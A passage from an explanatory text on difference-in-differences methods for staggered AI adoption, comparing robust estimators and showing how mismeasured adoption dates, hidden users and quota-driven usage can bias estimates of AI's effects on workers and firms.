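The method's main weakness is that it relies on a single baseline period. If the early firm's output had been 2 points low in period 1 by chance, both of its estimated effects would be 2 points too high. But the method assumes less about earlier periods. De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfoeuille note that a cohort may have been on a different trend before its baseline, as long as its trend is parallel from the baseline onwards.

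Parallel trends may hold only among similar firms, so Callaway and Sant'Anna also allow the comparison firms to be reweighted to resemble the cohort. Let p be the probability that a firm with given characteristics belongs to the cohort rather than the comparison group. Each comparison firm gets a weight proportional to p/(1 − p). Suppose a cohort has 75 software firms and 20 others, and the comparison group has 25 software firms and 80 others. The weights are 3 for software firms and 0.25 for the others, so the weighted comparison group matches the cohort's 75 software firms and 20 others. If nearly every software firm had adopted AI, the one or two that had not would represent the whole industry in the comparison group.

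A study with twelve quarterly cohorts has 78 effects to estimate by the twelfth quarter. Ordinary 95 percent confidence intervals would miss about four of them on average. Callaway and Sant'Anna therefore use a bootstrap to compute wider bands that cover all the effects at once with 95 percent probability.

### Choosing the weights

The three effects can reasonably be averaged in at least three ways. Weighting the cells equally gives (2 + 8 + 2)/3 = 4. Averaging within each event time first gives 2 for the period of adoption and 8 for the period after, which average to 5. Averaging within each cohort first gives 5 for the early firm and 2 for the late one, which average to 3.5. None of these averages is more robust than the others, and researchers who report a Callaway–Sant'Anna estimate should state which one they used.

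The cell average counts a firm once for every period it has used AI, so it gives more weight to early adopters. If firms that expect the largest gains adopt first, the cell average overstates the gain to a typical adopter, and Callaway and Sant'Anna prefer the cohort average in that case. *Difference in Differences with Time-Varying Covariates* (2022) also uses the cohort average as its overall effect, because it is the average over everyone who ever takes part. The software guide *Why not two-way fixed effects* presents the cell average, under the command "estat simple", as the closest analogue to the TWFE coefficient. This makes it useful for comparison with TWFE, but Callaway and Sant'Anna consider it unlikely to be the right summary when effects vary.

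As the first section noted, the mix of firms in an event-time average changes from one event time to the next. Callaway and Sant'Anna give an example in which every cohort's effect fades, yet the event-time average rises, because only the early adopters, who gain most, are observed for long. They avoid this by averaging over the same cohorts at every event time. In the first section's employment example, this changes the averages from 0.2, 2.4 and 10 percent to 1, 4 and 10 percent, but it excludes 80 of the 100 adopters.

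### A regression with separate effects for each cohort

The Sun–Abraham estimator, also called the interaction-weighted estimator, keeps the event-study regression but estimates a separate path of effects for each cohort. The regression includes an indicator for each combination of cohort and event time, except event time −1, which is the baseline. Never-adopters serve as the controls. The researcher then averages the coefficients at each event time, weighting each cohort by its share of the firms observed at that event time.

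For the three firms, the Sun–Abraham regression gives effects of 2 on adoption and 8 one period later for the early firm, and a lead of 0 and an effect of 2 on adoption for the late firm. The averages are 0 before adoption, 2 on adoption and 8 one period later. The method improves on the ordinary event study when effects differ between cohorts. In the variant where the late firm gains 7 points at once, the ordinary regression produced a false lead of −2. The Sun–Abraham regression correctly gives a lead of 0 and average effects of 4.5 on adoption and 8 one period later.

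With never-adopters as controls and no covariates, Sun–Abraham gives the same cohort-period estimates as Callaway and Sant'Anna. It is faster because it runs as one regression, but less flexible because it does not use not-yet-adopters as controls. If there are no never-adopters, it uses the last cohort to adopt as the control group, and the periods after that cohort adopts must be dropped.

### Imputing what would have happened

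Borusyak, Jaravel and Spiess proposed directly predicting what each adopter's outcome would have been without AI. They estimate firm and period intercepts using only observations of firms not yet using AI. Adding a firm's intercept to a period's intercept gives the predicted outcome for that firm in that period. They then subtract the predictions from adopters' actual outcomes and average the differences.

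In the example, six cells remain: the early firm's first period, the late firm's first two and all three of the never-adopter's. They imply that without AI, the early firm's output would have been 13 in period 2 and 14 in period 3, and the late firm's would have been 9 in period 3. Subtracting these from the actual outputs of 15, 22 and 11 again gives effects of 2, 8 and 2.

Gardner independently derived the same estimator in the form of a two-stage regression. Wooldridge's version is a single regression with firm and period intercepts and an indicator for each cohort in each period after its adoption. De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfoeuille note that in some cases it gives numerically the same estimates as imputation. Wooldridge's regression is almost the same as Sun and Abraham's, but it has no indicators for the periods before adoption, so its baseline is all of those periods, while theirs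 is only the last one.

Callaway and Sant'Anna's estimator is also a kind of imputation, as *Difference-in-Differences for Policy Evaluation* (2022) explains. It predicts what an adopter's outcome would have been without AI by taking the adopter's outcome in the baseline period and adding the comparison firms' average growth since then. The three methods therefore differ mainly in the baseline they use.

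### Stacking cohorts

Some researchers build the clean comparisons into the data. For each cohort of adopters, they make a dataset containing that cohort and firms that do not adopt during a fixed window around its adoption date. They then stack the datasets and run one regression, with separate firm and period intercepts for each dataset. Cengiz, Dube, Lindner and Zipperer popularised this method in a 2019 study of minimum wages.

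Stacking removes comparisons with firms that already use AI, but least squares still determines each cohort's weight. A cohort whose dataset has N adopters and M comparison firms gets a weight proportional to NM/(N + M). Suppose two cohorts have 100 adopters each, but the first has 300 comparison firms and the second has 100. Their weights are proportional to 75 and 50, so they count for 60 and 40 percent of the estimate. If AI raises output by 2 percent in the first cohort and 7 percent in the second, the stacked regression gives 4 percent, although the average gain across adopters is 4.5 percent.

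Stacking gives neither of the two effects a negative weight, so the estimate stays between them. But firms not yet using AI become scarcer as AI spreads, so stacking tends to give too little weight to the latest adopters, who have the newest tools. Reweighting the comparison firms so that each cohort counts in proportion to its number of adopters fixes this. Stacking also uses the same fixed window for every cohort, so if one adopted too near the end of the data, researchers have to drop it or shorten the window for all of them.

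### Long baselines, short baselines and misleading plots

Averaging over many pre-adoption periods reduces noise in the baseline. Imputation has the lowest variance of any linear unbiased estimator if errors are equally variable and uncorrelated over time. De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfoeuille consider this assumption often implausible. A firm's headcount, for example, depends heavily on its headcount in the previous quarter. In simulations they report, imputation still tends to be more precise when errors are moderately correlated over time.

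The drawback is more reliance on data from long before adoption. The table covers an example with one adopter, observed for twelve quarters before adoption, and a group of comparison firms. It gives the error in the estimated effect for the quarter of adoption, in log points, and the standard error under uncorrelated noise.

| | Baseline: last quarter | Baseline: all twelve quarters |
|---|---|---|
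| Error if the adopter was already growing 1 point a quarter faster | 1 | 6.5 |
| Error if delayed hiring lowered its headcount by 3 points in the last quarter | 3 | 0.25 |
| Standard error (last-quarter baseline = 1) | 1 | 0.74 |

Imputation is much worse if adopters were on a different trend, and much better if they held back hiring just before adopting. Both are plausible for AI. A fast-growing start-up fits the first row, and a company that freezes recruitment while it waits for a new system fits the second. Even when neither estimator is clearly right, a large gap between their results suggests that adopters were already diverging from other firms before they adopted.

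The choice of baseline also affects the plots. Jonathan Roth warned in *Interpreting Event-Studies from Recent Difference-in-Differences Methods* (2024) that the default plots from popular programs use different baselines before and after adoption. Suppose AI has no effect, but adopters outgrow the comparison firms by 1 point in every period, with four periods observed before adoption:

| Event time | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
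|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same baseline throughout (−1) | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Callaway–Sant'Anna default | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Imputation, leads measured from −4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 |

The first row is a straight line, which shows that nothing changed at adoption. In the second, each lead is the change since the previous period, while each effect is the change since event time −1, so the plot is flat before adoption and climbs afterward. This looks like a growing effect of AI. Researchers can avoid the problem by choosing the common-baseline option, and readers should check which kind of baseline a plot uses before trusting its shape.

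### When firms cancel or use AI to different degrees

The methods so far assume that a firm either uses AI or doesn't, and that it never stops once it starts. This is restrictive, since de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfoeuille found that only 19 percent of the 26 highly cited TWFE articles they surveyed had a treatment of this kind.

Their own estimators compare a firm whose treatment changes with firms that started from the same level and did not change. They would compare a firm that goes from 10 to 20 AI licences per hundred staff with firms that stay at 10. The simplest version assumes that only current use matters. If past use matters too, the controls must have kept their original level since the start of the panel, and the estimated effects can combine firms with different histories of use. For instance, the estimated effect one year after first adoption would include both firms that kept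 their subscription and firms that had cancelled it.

These methods need firms whose AI use stays the same or nearly the same. This is a serious obstacle for studies of national adoption rates, which change in every country every year. When the survey appeared in 2022, no estimator was available for a continuous treatment that keeps changing for everyone and has lasting effects.

### An AI assistant for customer-service agents

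The best-known study of staggered generative AI adoption takes place inside one company, so its adopters are workers. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond's *Generative AI at Work* (2024; *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, 2025) followed 5,172 agents who give technical support by chat for a Fortune 500 seller of business software. An AI assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-3 suggested replies to the agents and linked to internal documents, and agents could ignore it.

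Most of the rollout took place in the autumn of 2020 and the following winter. On average, 5 percent of a team's active agents had access in October 2020, and 70 percent had it by January 2021. Agents had to attend a three-hour training session before getting access. Two trainers with other full-time duties ran all the sessions, and the budget capped the number of places, so agents on the same team started at different times. This is better than letting each worker choose a date, but managers still decided who went first. Agents who later got access were already resolving 2.0 problems an hour, compared with 1.7 for those who never did.

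The main estimate comes from a TWFE regression that also controls for months of experience. Access raised resolutions by 0.30 an hour (standard error 0.03), which is 15 percent of the pre-access average of 1.97. Chats became 3.7 minutes shorter, and agents handled more of them at once. Neither the share of problems resolved nor customer satisfaction changed significantly.

The gains varied widely with agents' earlier performance and experience. Agents in the lowest fifth by earlier performance resolved 0.53 more problems an hour, a gain of 36 percent, while those in the top fifth gained 0.02, indistinguishable from zero. Agents in their first month gained 0.71, compared with 0.03 for those with over a year of experience. The best agents also had slightly lower resolution rates and satisfaction scores after getting access. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in customer service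 at Alibaba, likewise reports evidence that AI can disrupt the workflows of top performers.

An appendix table repeats the main estimate with four robust estimators:

| Estimator | Extra resolutions per hour | Standard error | Percent of pre-access average |
|---|---|---|---|
| TWFE | 0.30 | 0.03 | 15 |
| de Chaisemartin–D'Haultfœuille | 0.22 | 0.04 | 11 |
| Callaway–Sant'Anna | 0.49 | 0.06 | 25 |
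| Sun–Abraham | 0.52 | 0.09 | 26 |
| Imputation | 0.58 | 0.07 | 29 |

All five estimates are positive, with confidence intervals that exclude zero, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues call them similar. But the largest is more than two and a half times the smallest, and the intervals for TWFE and Callaway–Sant'Anna do not overlap. Judging whether the tool is worth its price therefore requires considering gains from 11 to 29 percent.

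The estimates may differ partly because the estimators measure different effects. The de Chaisemartin–D'Haultfœuille estimate cited in the table covers only the effect when access begins, whereas the others include later months. New hires may also explain some of the range. About 300 of the roughly 1,650 agents who ever had access appear in the data only with access, often because they had it from their first day. Callaway–Sant'Anna and imputation cannot use these agents because they have no pre-access baseline. In the TWFE regression, they can serve only as already-treated controls. New agents with the assistant went from 1.8 to more than 3 resolutions an hour within five months, while agents without it took eight to ten months to reach 2.5. Using the new agents with access as controls subtracts their faster improvement, which would lower the TWFE estimate. The experience controls remove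 only the part of that improvement common to all agents.

Two other checks leave the range about as wide. The first uses a pilot in August 2020 that randomised about 50 agents. The record of who was in the control group is missing, so the check compares the 22 treated agents with everyone who did not have access, which gives a gain of 0.20. The second uses the date an agent's team first got access instead of the agent's own date, and gives a gain of 0.55.

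The study also has no data on wages or overall labour demand. A gain in chats resolved per hour could lead the company to hire fewer agents or to offer more support.

### AI adoption at listed companies

Rice and Guerrini apply a robust estimator to whole firms. They count a firm as an adopter from the second consecutive quarter in which its earnings calls mention using AI. Their panel covers 13,331 listed firms between 2010 and 2025. They match each adopter to a firm in the same sector that never adopted and had similar size, growth, margins and debt over the previous eight quarters, which gives 1,296 pairs. The outcomes are annual growth rates, so an effect of −1 means that annual growth was one percentage point lower than it would have been without adoption.

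| Effect on annual growth, percentage points | TWFE | Sun–Abraham |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | −1.43 (0.38) | −0.95 (0.29) |
| Revenue | −2.04 (0.54) | −1.14 (0.47) |
| Revenue per employee | −0.62 (0.52) | −0.17 (0.44) |

Standard errors are in brackets. The Sun–Abraham estimates are smaller but have the same signs, and the employment and revenue effects remain statistically significant. If employment growth stays about one percentage point lower for the three years covered, adopters end up with roughly 3 percent fewer staff than they would have had. Revenue falls by about as much, so revenue per employee does not measurably change.

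Negative weights probably explain little of the gap between the columns. Half of the matched firms never adopt, so by the rule in the previous section, a cell could have a negative weight only if its firm had used AI for more than half of the panel, which means it adopted before 2018, when adoption was rare. The columns also differ in the period they cover and the baseline they use. TWFE averages over every quarter after adoption and uses all earlier quarters as the baseline, while the Sun–Abraham figures cover the first 13 quarters and use the quarter just before adoption. In a draft from March 2026, with a looser definition of adoption and 1,333 pairs, the order was reversed, with estimates of −1.1 under TWFE and −1.3 under Callaway–Sant'Anna.

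Rice and Guerrini then split the data at the release of ChatGPT. The results for employment and revenue per employee are in the first section. Revenue growth was 1.75 points lower among adopters before the release and 0.73 points higher afterwards, though the second figure is smaller than its standard error. They see this as a J-curve, in which productivity dips while firms pay for data, software and reorganisation, then rises. They also see signs that newer AI replaces labour.

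The estimates from running the regression separately on the quarters before and after the release are harder to interpret than the main result. Firms that adopted in 2020, for example, have no pre-adoption quarters in the later sample, so it contains no proper baseline for their outcomes. Only firms that adopted after the release have a baseline in that sample, and they have at most three years of data. This may be why the employment estimates for the two windows, −0.34 and −0.69, are both smaller in magnitude than the −0.95 for the whole period. Rice and Guerrini advise comparing the windows with each other and not with the whole-period estimate, but the missing baselines affect that comparison too.

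They list further caveats. A company can talk about AI without using it much, and may start talking about it when already planning to restructure. Interest rates rose and technology companies cut costs just as generative AI arrived. Without US technology firms, the employment effect is −0.76 points, smaller but still significant. The decline is concentrated in mid-sized listed companies, at −1.87 points, with no significant effect at small or large ones. The sample doesn't cover private firms, which may have hired the workers that listed companies did not.

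### How often the estimator changes the conclusion

Robust estimators sometimes overturn published results. Jakiela cites work by Baker, Larcker and Wang showing that estimates of how US banking deregulation affected inequality were biased because the effect grew over time. When Callaway and Sant'Anna studied minimum wage increases, a TWFE regression with separate period effects for each region showed no reduction in teenage employment, while their own estimator showed one. But their test rejected parallel trends even among counties with similar characteristics, so changing the estimator did not settle whether the increases reduced teenage employment.

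The broadest evidence comes from political science, where *Causal Panel Analysis under Parallel Trends* (Chiu, Lan, Liu and Xu, 2025) re-estimated 49 studies from leading journals with six robust estimators. The new estimates mostly had the same sign as the originals but varied a lot in size, much as they did for the customer-service agents. Parallel trends clearly failed in a few studies, and many more offered little evidence for it. Many also had too little data to detect an effect once the analysis allowed for varying effects and modest departures from parallel trends.

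Low power is partly due to the robust estimators themselves, which discard comparisons that TWFE uses. In the customer-service study, their standard errors are 1.3 to 2.9 times as large as TWFE's. In Rice and Guerrini's March draft, the Callaway–Sant'Anna estimate for employment was larger than the TWFE estimate but not significant at the 5 percent level (p = 0.064, against 0.003 for TWFE). Because of this loss of power, Jakiela considers TWFE preferable where its assumptions are plausible, and de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfoeuille say it is unclear whether researchers should always abandon it.

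In firm-level studies of AI, the choice of comparison firms can matter more than the choice of estimator. In the same draft, the TWFE estimate for employment growth was −0.2 points when adopters were compared with all non-adopters and −1.1 points when they were compared with matched ones. Switching from TWFE to Callaway–Sant'Anna on the matched firms changed the estimate by only another 0.2 points.

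## Establishing when, and how intensively, a firm adopted AI

Every estimator described so far takes the adoption date as given, but researchers infer that date from a survey answer, a payment or some other trace. A wrong date puts a firm in the wrong cohort or in the comparison group, and switching between these estimators does not fix the error.

Even a well-documented firm can have several defensible adoption dates. Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Less Is More*, studied a medical-device company in China that opened an internal AI assistant to about 5,000 sales, research, technical and administrative staff on 1 March 2025. By the end of March, 14.8 percent of them had tried it. The company then made it compulsory, and the share rose to 46 percent by the end of April and 55 percent by the end of May. The adoption date could be in March, April or May, depending on how adoption is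 defined, even though the researchers had the text and time of every query.

### What each signal misses

| Signal | What sets the adoption date | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Official survey | First "yes" to a question about recent use | Use unknown to the person answering; changes between survey rounds |
| Executive survey | An executive's answer about the firm | Timing, if the survey asks only once |
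| Payments to AI vendors | First payment, or first sustained run of payments | Free tools; AI built into other software; payments from other accounts |
| Job advertisements | First advertisement that asks for AI skills | Firms that buy ready-made tools and hire nobody to run them |
| Earnings calls | First statement that the firm uses AI | Private firms; use that managers do not mention |
| Software logs | First activity on a particular product | Other vendors' products; employees' personal accounts |

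Payment records give the most precise dates for many firms at once. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) uses data from Ramp, a company that processes corporate card and bill payments, and reports that more than half of businesses were paying for AI by September 2026. It warns that the data leave out free tools and AI features inside other software. Surveys may also miss AI features inside other software. The Economic Innovation Group's *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) notes that workers may not know that their specialised software contains AI.

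Job advertisements made more sense as a signal of AI adoption when firms had to build AI to use it. Kharazian and colleagues point out that firms now adopt generative AI through subscriptions and metered access, which need no specialist staff. Software logs record actual use, but usually of only one product. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026), for instance, compares groups of ChatGPT Enterprise users six months after their firm adopted the product. A firm that had used a competitor's chatbot for the previous year would appear in such data as a new adopter of AI.

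The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey is the best source for the share of firms that use AI, but a poor one for dating adoption. It contacts each firm once every 12 weeks for a year and then, according to the Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology*, leaves the firm out of the sample for at least another year. Each firm can therefore answer four or five times at most, and only about 10 percent of firms responded during the AI supplement of late 2025 and early 2026. Many firms that use AI will have started before their first answer, so their adoption date is unknown. The question about AI use also covers only the previous two weeks, so an occasional user may answer yes, then no, then yes again.

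### From 18 percent to 78 percent

Around the end of 2025, the Census supplement put AI adoption among US firms at 18 percent, while the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's Survey of Business Uncertainty, which questions executives, put it at 78 percent. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, explains that the two figures measure different things. The Census figure counts every firm equally, so it mainly reflects firms with fewer than 50 employees, which make up 95 percent of US firms. The Atlanta figure weights firms by employment, so it estimates the share of the workforce at firms that use AI.

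*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that weighting by employment raises the Census Bureau's figure from 18 to 32 percent, which closes only 14 of the 60 points in the gap. This suggests that such differences in samples and units are not the main reason for the gap, although Allen thinks they probably are. Allen's other explanations must therefore matter a good deal. Census respondents may take the question to mean substantial use, and senior executives may feel pressure to report AI as an efficiency measure. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) found that 69 percent of firms in four countries use AI, and they observe that published estimates differ by more than a factor of ten.

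Small changes in the wording of a survey question can have a large effect on the measured adoption rate. The Census survey used to ask whether a firm used AI in "producing goods or services", but since November 2025 it has asked about use in "any of its business functions". The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) shows that the measured rate rose from about 10 to 17 percent when the question changed. It also compares the old question with a European survey that lists eight AI technologies and asks about use for any business purpose. If the relationship between narrow and broad use in Europe also held in the United States, 34 percent of US firms would have been using AI in early 2025.

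A researcher who dated adoption from Census answers would count many firms as new adopters in November 2025 only because the question had changed. Period intercepts would not remove this error, because its size differed between industries. Allen calculates that the new question raised the measured adoption rate by 159 percent in manufacturing and by 47 percent in professional services.

The series broke again on 19 October 2026, when the Census Bureau, following an executive order, began asking about "Super Intelligence or SI" with a new list of examples (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*). IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) reports that more firms answered "do not know" after the change. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that the rate of AI use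 was 17 to 20 percent between December 2025 and May 2026. A chart of the Census data in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* shows a rate of 24.6 percent by early October, just before the new wording.

### Hidden users in the comparison group

Suppose a share m of the firms recorded as non-adopters in fact use AI. If parallel trends holds for what all firms would have done without AI, then

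DiD = (effect on recorded adopters) − m × (change since the baseline in the effect on hidden users)

If the hidden users started using AI after the baseline period and gain as much as the recorded adopters, the estimate is the true effect times 1 − m. The adoption rates above give some idea of how large m could be. Each row of the table assumes a different rate of true use and a true effect of 10 percent.

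| Source for true use | Recorded rate (%) | True rate (%) | Hidden users among recorded non-adopters (%) | Estimated effect (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms reporting use by their workers | 18 | 23 | 6 | 9.4 |
| Projection from European surveys | 17 | 34 | 20 | 8.0 |
| Executive survey, employment-weighted | 32 | 78 | 68 | 3.2 |

The first row is a minimum. In the Census supplement, 23 percent of firms reported that workers used generative AI and 18 percent reported that the firm used AI, so at least 5 percent reported use by workers but not by the firm. The last row is probably too pessimistic, because it treats any use an executive mentions as equivalent to the use a firm reports to the Census Bureau.

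Hidden AI use among comparison firms can reverse the sign of an estimate as well as shrink it towards zero. If recorded adopters gain 2 percent, and 30 percent of the comparison firms are hidden users who gain 10 percent, the estimate is −1 percent. As the share of comparison firms using AI unrecorded grows, the average gain subtracted from the adopters' gain also grows, so a steady gain from AI can look like one that fades. Hidden users leave the estimate unbiased only if the effect on them had levelled off before the baseline.

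Wrong dates for firms that did adopt AI distort how the estimated effect changes over time, as well as its size. In the next example, AI raises output by 6 percent immediately and permanently. The recorded date is correct for a third of adopters, one period too early for another third and one period too late for the rest.

| Event time | −2 | −1 (baseline) | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True effect | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
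| Estimate with dating errors | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

Firms whose recorded adoption date is too late have already made their gains in the baseline period, so they show no effect after that date. The average effect then seems to start before adoption and build up gradually, even though each firm's gain was immediate. Economists often read a slow build-up as evidence that firms are learning to use AI, but imprecise dates can produce the same pattern.

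### Dating adoption by the first detected output

Errors in dating adoption are more dangerous when they depend on the outcome than when they are random. For example, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, applied a text detector to the abstracts of 2.1 million preprints. They dated a researcher's adoption of AI to the first paper after ChatGPT's release that the detector flagged, and compared adopters with similar non-adopters. Output on the preprint server arXiv was 36.2 percent higher after adoption, and the increases on two other servers were larger. They did not claim that AI caused the increase, and warned that the adoption time might itself depend on productivity.

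Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, showed that this dating rule produces an apparent increase even when AI has no effect. Let y be a researcher's number of papers in a month, drawn from the same distribution every month with mean μ. The detector flags each paper with probability p, independently of the others. If the researcher submits n papers, the probability that at least one gets a flag is

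q(n) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

This rises with n, so the first month with a flag tends to be a productive one. The more important bias is in the month before it, which serves as the baseline. That month has no flagged papers, since otherwise it would have been the adoption month, and months without flagged papers tend to have few papers. Months after the adoption date are not selected this way and their output averages μ again, so the comparison is between ordinary months and months selected for low output.

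If y follows a Poisson distribution, the probability of n papers is proportional to μ^n/n!. Selecting months with no flag multiplies this by (1 − p)^n, which gives a probability proportional to [μ(1 − p)]^n/n!. This is another Poisson distribution, with mean μ(1 − p). In every month after adoption, the false effect in logs is

log μ − log[μ(1 − p)] = −log(1 − p)

With p = 0.3, this is 0.36 log units, or an increase of 43 percent. It does not depend on μ, so prolific and occasional authors show the same false gain. For a researcher who averages one paper a month, the expected figures are:

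| | Before adoption | Adoption month | After adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged researcher | 0.70 | 1.86 | 1.00 |
| Researcher never flagged | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The usual checks do not detect the problem. Output before adoption is flat because every month between ChatGPT's release and a researcher's first flag is selected in the same way, for having no flag. Researchers who are never flagged meet that condition in every month, so the comparison group's output is flat too. The jump in the adoption month might have raised suspicion, but the original graph omitted that month. Renault and colleagues restored it and found a sharp surge in output.

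They also simulated 100,000 researchers over 30 months, with no effect of AI on output, and repeated the simulation 1,000 times. When they used the date of first detection as the adoption date, a standard test at the 5 percent level found a positive effect in 99.8 percent of the simulations. When they assigned adoption dates at random, the test found one in 4.9 percent. Other modern estimators for staggered adoption gave similar results.

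The problem would remain even with a perfect detector. The formula would still hold, with p as the share of papers that really involved AI, provided that researchers decide separately for each paper whether to use it. Researchers might instead switch to AI once, at a random time, and use it for every paper afterward. The detected date would then be late for anyone who submitted nothing in the month of the switch, and the baseline for those researchers would be a month with no papers. The false gain would be 58 percent for someone who averages one paper a month and 5 percent for someone who averages three. This kind of rule therefore produces the largest false gains where the events that can reveal adoption are rare.

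### Placebos and a reply

To test the argument on real data, Renault and colleagues rebuilt the original study from arXiv records and replaced the detector's flags with ones that carry no information about AI. In one placebo test they flagged papers at random, and in another they flagged papers whose abstracts contained the word "data", "paper" or "find". In a third they kept the detector but moved the whole study to the period before ChatGPT.

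| Flagging rule | Average effect after adoption (log units) |
|---|---|
| AI detector, replication of the original | 0.36 |
| Neutral words | 0.37 |
| Random flags, average of three rates | 0.30 |
| AI detector, January 2020 to June 2022 | 0.11 |

The random flags gave 0.16, 0.31 and 0.44 at rates of 10, 20 and 30 percent, while the Poisson formula predicts 0.11, 0.22 and 0.36. One likely reason for the excess is that real researchers publish in bursts, which makes months without a flag even less representative than under a Poisson distribution.

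Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*, replied in August. They accept that the bias exists but dispute its size. If AI really does raise output, productive researchers are more likely both to be true adopters and to receive a random flag, so a placebo picks up part of the true effect. They also object that the placebo rates were not those of their detector, which flags 14.7 percent of papers at its main threshold. (At that rate the Poisson formula gives 0.16, so the match between the 0.36 for p = 0.3 and the 0.36 in the replication is a coincidence.)

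When they assigned flags at random at the same rate as the detector, the detector's estimate was still 0.119 log units higher than the estimate from the random flags (95 percent confidence interval 0.068 to 0.169). At a stricter threshold, the excess was 0.183. They describe the bias as small relative to the association, but that is hard to reconcile with the excess of 0.119, which is only about a third of the 0.36 in the replication. However, the two analyses built their data separately, and the placebo may overstate the bias.

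Kusumegi and colleagues' alternative designs are more persuasive. One dates adoption in 2023 and compares output in the first half of 2024 with the first half of 2022. Output rose by 17.3 percent, whereas it fell by 0.9 percent in the same comparison on data from before ChatGPT. This design measures output outside the period used to date adoption, but it has no control group to account for other changes between 2022 and 2024. Another design matches newly flagged researchers with researchers who had the same output that month but had not yet been flagged. The estimated effect is 0.068 log units, or 7 percent, which they consider a lower bound because some of the controls later adopt AI. They also find that researchers write more in the quarter after their papers receive high scores from the detector.

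The null results before ChatGPT are a slightly weak test, because the detector flags fewer papers from that period and a lower flag rate produces a smaller bias. Even so, a positive association probably remains, though well below the original 36 percent. Neither side claims to have shown that AI caused it.

### Firm-level rules with the same flaw

The argument should also apply to firms whenever the outcome affects the chance of being recorded as an adopter. This may happen in a study of employment that dates adoption to a firm's first job advertisement mentioning AI, because a firm that advertises ten jobs has more chances to mention AI than a firm that advertises one.

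The problem is worse for headcount, because headcount accumulates hires. If the papers in the table for researchers are read as hires, each vacancy has a 30 percent chance of mentioning AI. Before its first advertisement that mentions AI, the adopter hires 0.70 people a month, the same as a firm that never mentions AI. It then hires 1.86 in the adoption month and 1.00 in each later month. Ignoring departures, its headcount is 1.2 higher than the other firm's immediately and 4.8 higher after a year. An event study would show parallel paths before adoption and a growing employment gain afterwards, even though AI had no effect. If only one vacancy in fifty mentions AI, the gap barely grows after adoption, but the initial jump is still about one person, or 5 percent in a firm of twenty.

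Spending thresholds may have a milder version of the problem. If an AI subscription costs $20 per user, a firm crosses a threshold of $100 a month when its fifth user joins, and hiring can make that happen sooner. Growth has less effect on rules based on earnings calls, because listed companies usually hold four calls a year however fast they are growing. A company-wide launch date does not depend on the volume of output, although managers may still choose it with the firm's prospects in mind.

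### Heavy and light users

A yes-or-no measure of adoption does not distinguish a firm with five chatbot subscriptions from one that has rebuilt its customer service around AI. Use is often light. Allen reports a survey of US individuals in which 41 percent of workers used generative AI for their job in November 2025, but only 12 percent had used it daily in the previous week. Many studies therefore compare heavy users with light ones. Kharazian and colleagues, for example, group adopters by AI spending per employee.

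If a researcher measures intensity as AI spending divided by current headcount, a firm that cuts staff will automatically appear to use AI more heavily, which would make AI look like a cause of job losses. Kharazian and colleagues avoid this by dividing by headcount in the month before adoption.

Choosing a good measure does not settle how to interpret the comparison. Callaway, Goodman-Bacon and Sant'Anna, in *Difference-in-Differences with a Continuous Treatment*, show that it needs a stronger assumption than the one used so far. Write ATT(x|z) for the average effect that level of use x would have on firms that chose level z, with H for heavy and L for light. Ordinary parallel trends, with firms not using AI as controls, identifies ATT(H|H) and ATT(L|L). The difference between these splits into two parts:

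ATT(H|H) − ATT(L|L) = [ATT(H|H) − ATT(L|H)] + [ATT(L|H) − ATT(L|L)]

The first bracket is what heavy users gain from using AI heavily instead of lightly. The second is how much more heavy users would gain than light users if both used AI lightly. Suppose heavy users gain 10 percent and light users 2 percent, and that the heavy users would have gained 9 percent even from light use. Heavier use then added only 1 percentage point, and the other 7 points of the gap come from differences between the two groups of firms. A light user that tripled its budget should therefore not expect to gain the full 8 points.

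Researchers can attribute the whole gap to heavier use only if they assume what Callaway and colleagues call strong parallel trends. Under this assumption, the firms that chose each level of use had the same average change in outcomes as all firms would have had at that level. This rules out firms choosing heavy use because they have more to gain from it, as one would expect sensible managers to do. Researchers cannot test the assumption with data from before adoption, because no firm was using AI then, so flat pre-trends are not evidence that more spending would bring more growth.

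### When recorded use becomes a target

Counting queries or spending is also reliable only if more recorded use means more real use. This can fail badly, as it did at the medical-device company. From April 2025 the company required 200 queries a month from each covered employee, with a formal warning for a first failure and a fine of 200 yuan, about 2 percent of monthly pay, for repeated failures. Even so, four in ten had never submitted a query by the end of June.

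Employees who used the assistant aimed for the quota. Among active users, 12 percent submitted exactly 200 queries in a month and 95 percent submitted no more than 220. Each of the last workdays of a month accounted for 7 to 8 percent of its queries, compared with about 3 percent a day earlier in the month. Gong and colleagues classified 31 percent of queries as personal, off-task or exact repeats of an earlier query by the same person. The last category misses reworded repeats, so the true share may be higher.

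In July, after complaints that the quota took too much time, headquarters lowered it to 100 in a memo that some branches treated as binding and others as guidance. Nineteen branches switched at once, others followed later, and fifteen still enforced the old quota in December. This gave Gong and colleagues a staggered design in which the lower quota was the treatment.

| Outcome | Effect of the lower target | Standard error |
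|---|---|---|
| Queries per employee per month | −28.7 | 5.8 |
| Repeated or off-task queries | −26.0 | 3.1 |
| Other, work-related queries | −2.7 | 4.6 |
| Sales per salesperson, log units | 0.07 | 0.03 |

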